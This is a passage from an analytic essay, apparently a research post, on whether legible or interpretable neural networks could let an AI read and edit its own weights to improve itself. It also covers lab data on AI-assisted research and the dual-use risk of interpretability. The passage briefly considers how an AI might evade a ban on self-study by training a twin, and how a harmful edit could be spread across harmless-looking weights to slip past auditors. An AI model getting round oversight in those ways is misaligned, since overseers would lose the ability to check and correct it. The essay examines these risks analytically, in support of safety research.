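Labelling a large model this way would take a lot of computing. The sparse GPT-3 imagined earlier would have 17.5 billion nonzero weights. With 100 candidate functions per weight and 50 tokens per function (a guess), an AI would write about 88 trillion tokens before testing any of them. That is 88 times the text used in the longest training run of EMO, the mixture-of-experts model with recognisable subjects. A developer could reduce the computing by trying fewer candidates or labelling only the weights that matter most.

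Label quality is a harder problem, since at best about 15% of the nonzero weights got a reliable label. The labels describe when a weight matters, but an editor also needs to know what the weight computes and what a better value would be. The labeller was also far more capable than the networks it labelled. An AI reading itself would have to explain a network as sophisticated as itself, and nobody has tested labelling under those conditions.

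One commenter on RicG's post doubted that a network could read itself. If its weights hold more features than it has dimensions, the commenter reasoned, only a larger network could interpret it, and interpreting that network would take a still larger one. This objection seems too strong, because an AI can store its weights in a file and study them a piece at a time, as a programmer does with a program too long to memorise. RicG replied that networks do seem to contain separable circuits, and had already noted that the AI could leave some parts unread and edit the rest.

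If ordinary networks are already as readable as Cammarata believes, an AI could start with those and would not need a network designed to be legible. That would make self-reading more likely, but legible design would be responsible for little of the resulting benefit or harm.

### Making a legible copy, editing it and copying back

A legible AI could also be inefficient to run. RicG assumes that algorithms extracted from a network would be efficient on available hardware, but considers this the post's shakiest assumption because GPUs already multiply matrices so well. Weight-sparse transformers have this problem, and need an estimated 100 to 1,000 times the compute of a dense model.

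An AI might avoid most of that cost by staying dense. It would train a legible copy of itself, find an improvement in the copy and carry the change back to the original. The bridges built by Gao and colleagues, which translate between a sparse and a dense model, are the closest thing to this:

| Step | What Gao and colleagues showed |
|---|---|
| Train a legible copy of a dense model | Done for small models with four layers |
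| Understand the copy | Done for parts of a few simple tasks |
| Find a change that makes the copy more capable | Not attempted |
| Carry the change back | Done for two choices between a pair of tokens, by adjusting activations |
| Check that nothing else got worse | Not measured |

The changes altered what the dense model wrote next but did not make it better at anything, and self-improvement depends on that missing third step.

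A full copy would also have to be worth its compute. Suppose making it takes 100 times as much compute as the original training run. Under the power law used earlier, with an illustrative α of 0.3, a dense model trained with that much compute would have about 75% less excess loss. Unless the AI's edits improved the model by more than that, it would do better to train a larger successor instead.

The strongest reply is that an AI could copy only its handling of one subject, such as arithmetic, and use that small copy for many edits. If making the copy took as much compute as the original run, the AI could instead double the compute of a dense run, which lowers the excess loss by about 19%. Improving arithmetic alone would hardly reduce the loss on ordinary text by that much, though it might still be worthwhile for an AI that needed arithmetic for its research.

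Two other methods might make it easier to copy edits back to the dense model. Several groups have tried to split a dense model's weights into a sum of learned components, so that editing a component would edit the model directly. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim caution that such components may reflect the objective used to find them rather than what the model computes. The AI could also train its dense version to imitate the edited copy. This needs no readable connection between the two, but it requires the training run that direct editing was meant to avoid.

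### Do deliberate edits beat further training?

RicG's best example is a small transformer that learned addition on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Researchers worked out its method, which was needlessly roundabout. A programmer who understood what the network was doing could replace it with about three lines of assembly code, which would be faster and exact. RicG compares training to evolution, which never produced steel bones because no series of small, useful steps leads to them. A designer can simply use steel, and might likewise find algorithms that training would never reach.

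One commenter, who had worked on neural networks and human cognition for a couple of decades, replied that arithmetic is a special case. People may plan, for example, by searching through possible moves. The search is a short algorithm, but it works well only with good guesses about which moves are promising. Those guesses come from large networks that store vast numbers of associations, and the commenter doubted that these networks would compress into a short program. Replacing a network with a fixed algorithm would also remove the ability to keep learning.

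The commenter's view fits the earlier examples of editing better than RicG's does, since the hand-written adder was easy to change only because addition has a short rule. A language model can also call a calculator, which gives it much of the benefit of exact arithmetic without changing any weights. RicG could rightly answer that nobody has looked very hard for designed algorithms, and an AI might find some that people have missed. But researchers' edits so far have changed facts, topics or closing quotation marks, while further training has repeatedly made models more capable in general.

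AI systems, meanwhile, already help to build their successors by writing code and running experiments. Anthropic reports these figures for its own work:

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Anthropic's caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times as much | Almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity |
| Researchers' own estimate of their output with AI, March 2026 | 4 times as much | The true gain was probably somewhat lower |
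| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | People fixed the goal and the tests in advance |
| Agents' progress on supervising a strong model with a weaker one | Closed 97% of the gap, against 23% for two researchers | The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models |
| How often the model suggested a better next step than a researcher | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Used only moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

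On the supervision problem, the two researchers worked for about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The next-step result comes from only 129 moments, and another copy of Claude did the judging.

None of this work required an AI to read its own weights. The AI rewrote training code, which both people and AI systems can already read. In a limited sense this is what Yudkowsky had in mind, except that the AI rewrites the code used to produce its successor, and people still set the goals.

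OpenAI's account is similar. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the company described progress towards an automated researcher. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI next aims to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. It also reports 3.1 workdays of agent work for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

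Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modelled whether such gains could lead to further gains. The answer depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Suppose that a 10% more capable AI makes research 5% more productive, an elasticity of 0.5, and that 10% more productive research makes the next AI 8% more capable, an elasticity of 0.8. The product of the two is 0.4, so an initial gain of 10% leads to another 4%, then 1.6%, and the total levels off at about 17%. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last.

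In a rough calculation with real data, they found that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening. They also allow that AI systems may get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at much else. The 52-fold speed-up could be a gain of this kind, since it came from a task with a fixed goal and an automatic check.

Direct editing would add a second feedback loop. If both loops run through the AI's capability, their products add, so in the made-up example the editing loop would need a product above 0.6 for growth to become self-sustaining. No edit has yet made a model more capable in general, so there is no data for estimating the editing loop's product.

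### Does interpretability speed up dangerous progress?

In the spring of 2023, Soares, Hobbhahn and Chan, and RicG all warned that interpretability research might help people or AI systems build more capable AI. Soares still supported the research. He thought the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that openly published work on capabilities was a much bigger problem. But he expected interpretability good enough to matter for safety to lead to serious capability improvements before it made AI safe. At that point, he wanted researchers to share results only within a network of people committed not to use them to advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

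Hobbhahn and Chan thought that a finding's potential to improve capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for safety, and that the lack of harm so far might only mean interpretability was not yet good enough to help with either one. They recommended showing risky work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

The people they consulted disagreed. One, named only as Richard, wanted to publish almost all of it. Neel Nanda cared more about which research people chose to do, and told newcomers to worry less. Stephen Casper observed that most methods for making networks interpretable also make them less capable, and thought this made such methods especially suitable for publication. A developer racing to build the most capable model has little reason to copy a legible design that makes its model worse, so the performance penalty limits how much legible designs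 could speed up the race, though this limit weakens as the penalty shrinks.

RicG wanted a ban on an AI studying its own weights or those of any copy, and hoped for a level of interpretability that would expose deception without enabling a redesign. A commenter asked whether an AI could evade the ban by training a twin on other hardware and studying that. Another replied that the twin would have different weights and perhaps different goals, so studying it would be less useful.

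The evidence since then is thin on both sides. *Interpretability externalities case study* discusses H3, a language-model architecture that some people saw as an example of interpretability improving capabilities. A commenter who had discussed it with Hobbhahn recalled that worry about H3 helped to prompt the 2023 post, but considered H3 weak evidence either way. *Barriers to mechanistic interpretability for AGI safety* predicts that most such research will lead to capabilities rather than oversight. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, credits the analysis of attention with fundamental improvements to models, though he counts this in the field's favour.

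Secrecy would also have drawbacks. The commenter 1a3orn replied to Soares that interpretability depends on good tools, and that tools improve because thousands of people use them, complain and make small fixes. 1a3orn would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if, five years on, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily. This argument is strong as long as interpretability improves gradually, but it would be weaker if a single discovery let an AI redesign itself.

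### Could people see what an AI had changed?

Legible networks might also make self-improvement safer, because people could see what had changed. When an AI trains a successor, almost every weight can change, and comparing the old and new weights reveals very little. The edit to the hand-written adder was small enough for a person to check completely. In a sparse network whose weights had reliable labels, an edit might come with a short list of changes and a prediction of where each would matter.

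One reply to RicG similarly argued that the benefits of automated interpretability come from using it to keep people involved, and disappear if people leave the AI to work alone. RicG answered that the process might move too fast for people to follow.

Code is much easier to read than weights, yet Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. The company now has Claude look for faults in every proposed change. When Anthropic ran this check on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The check would have missed the rest, and a self-editing AI might produce changes faster than Anthropic's engineers do now.

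Automated labels would let an auditor check some of an AI's claims without trusting it. Each label is a small program, so the auditor can rerun it on fresh text and see whether the weight matters where the AI predicted. But a harmful change could be spread over hundreds of weights whose labels are accurate and look harmless. Nanda had a similar worry, that readable neurons could combine into a dangerous plan.

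People would therefore need time as well as readable weights. According to Scientific American, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced models, so that society and safety research could catch up. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules the same weekend the company published its research figures.
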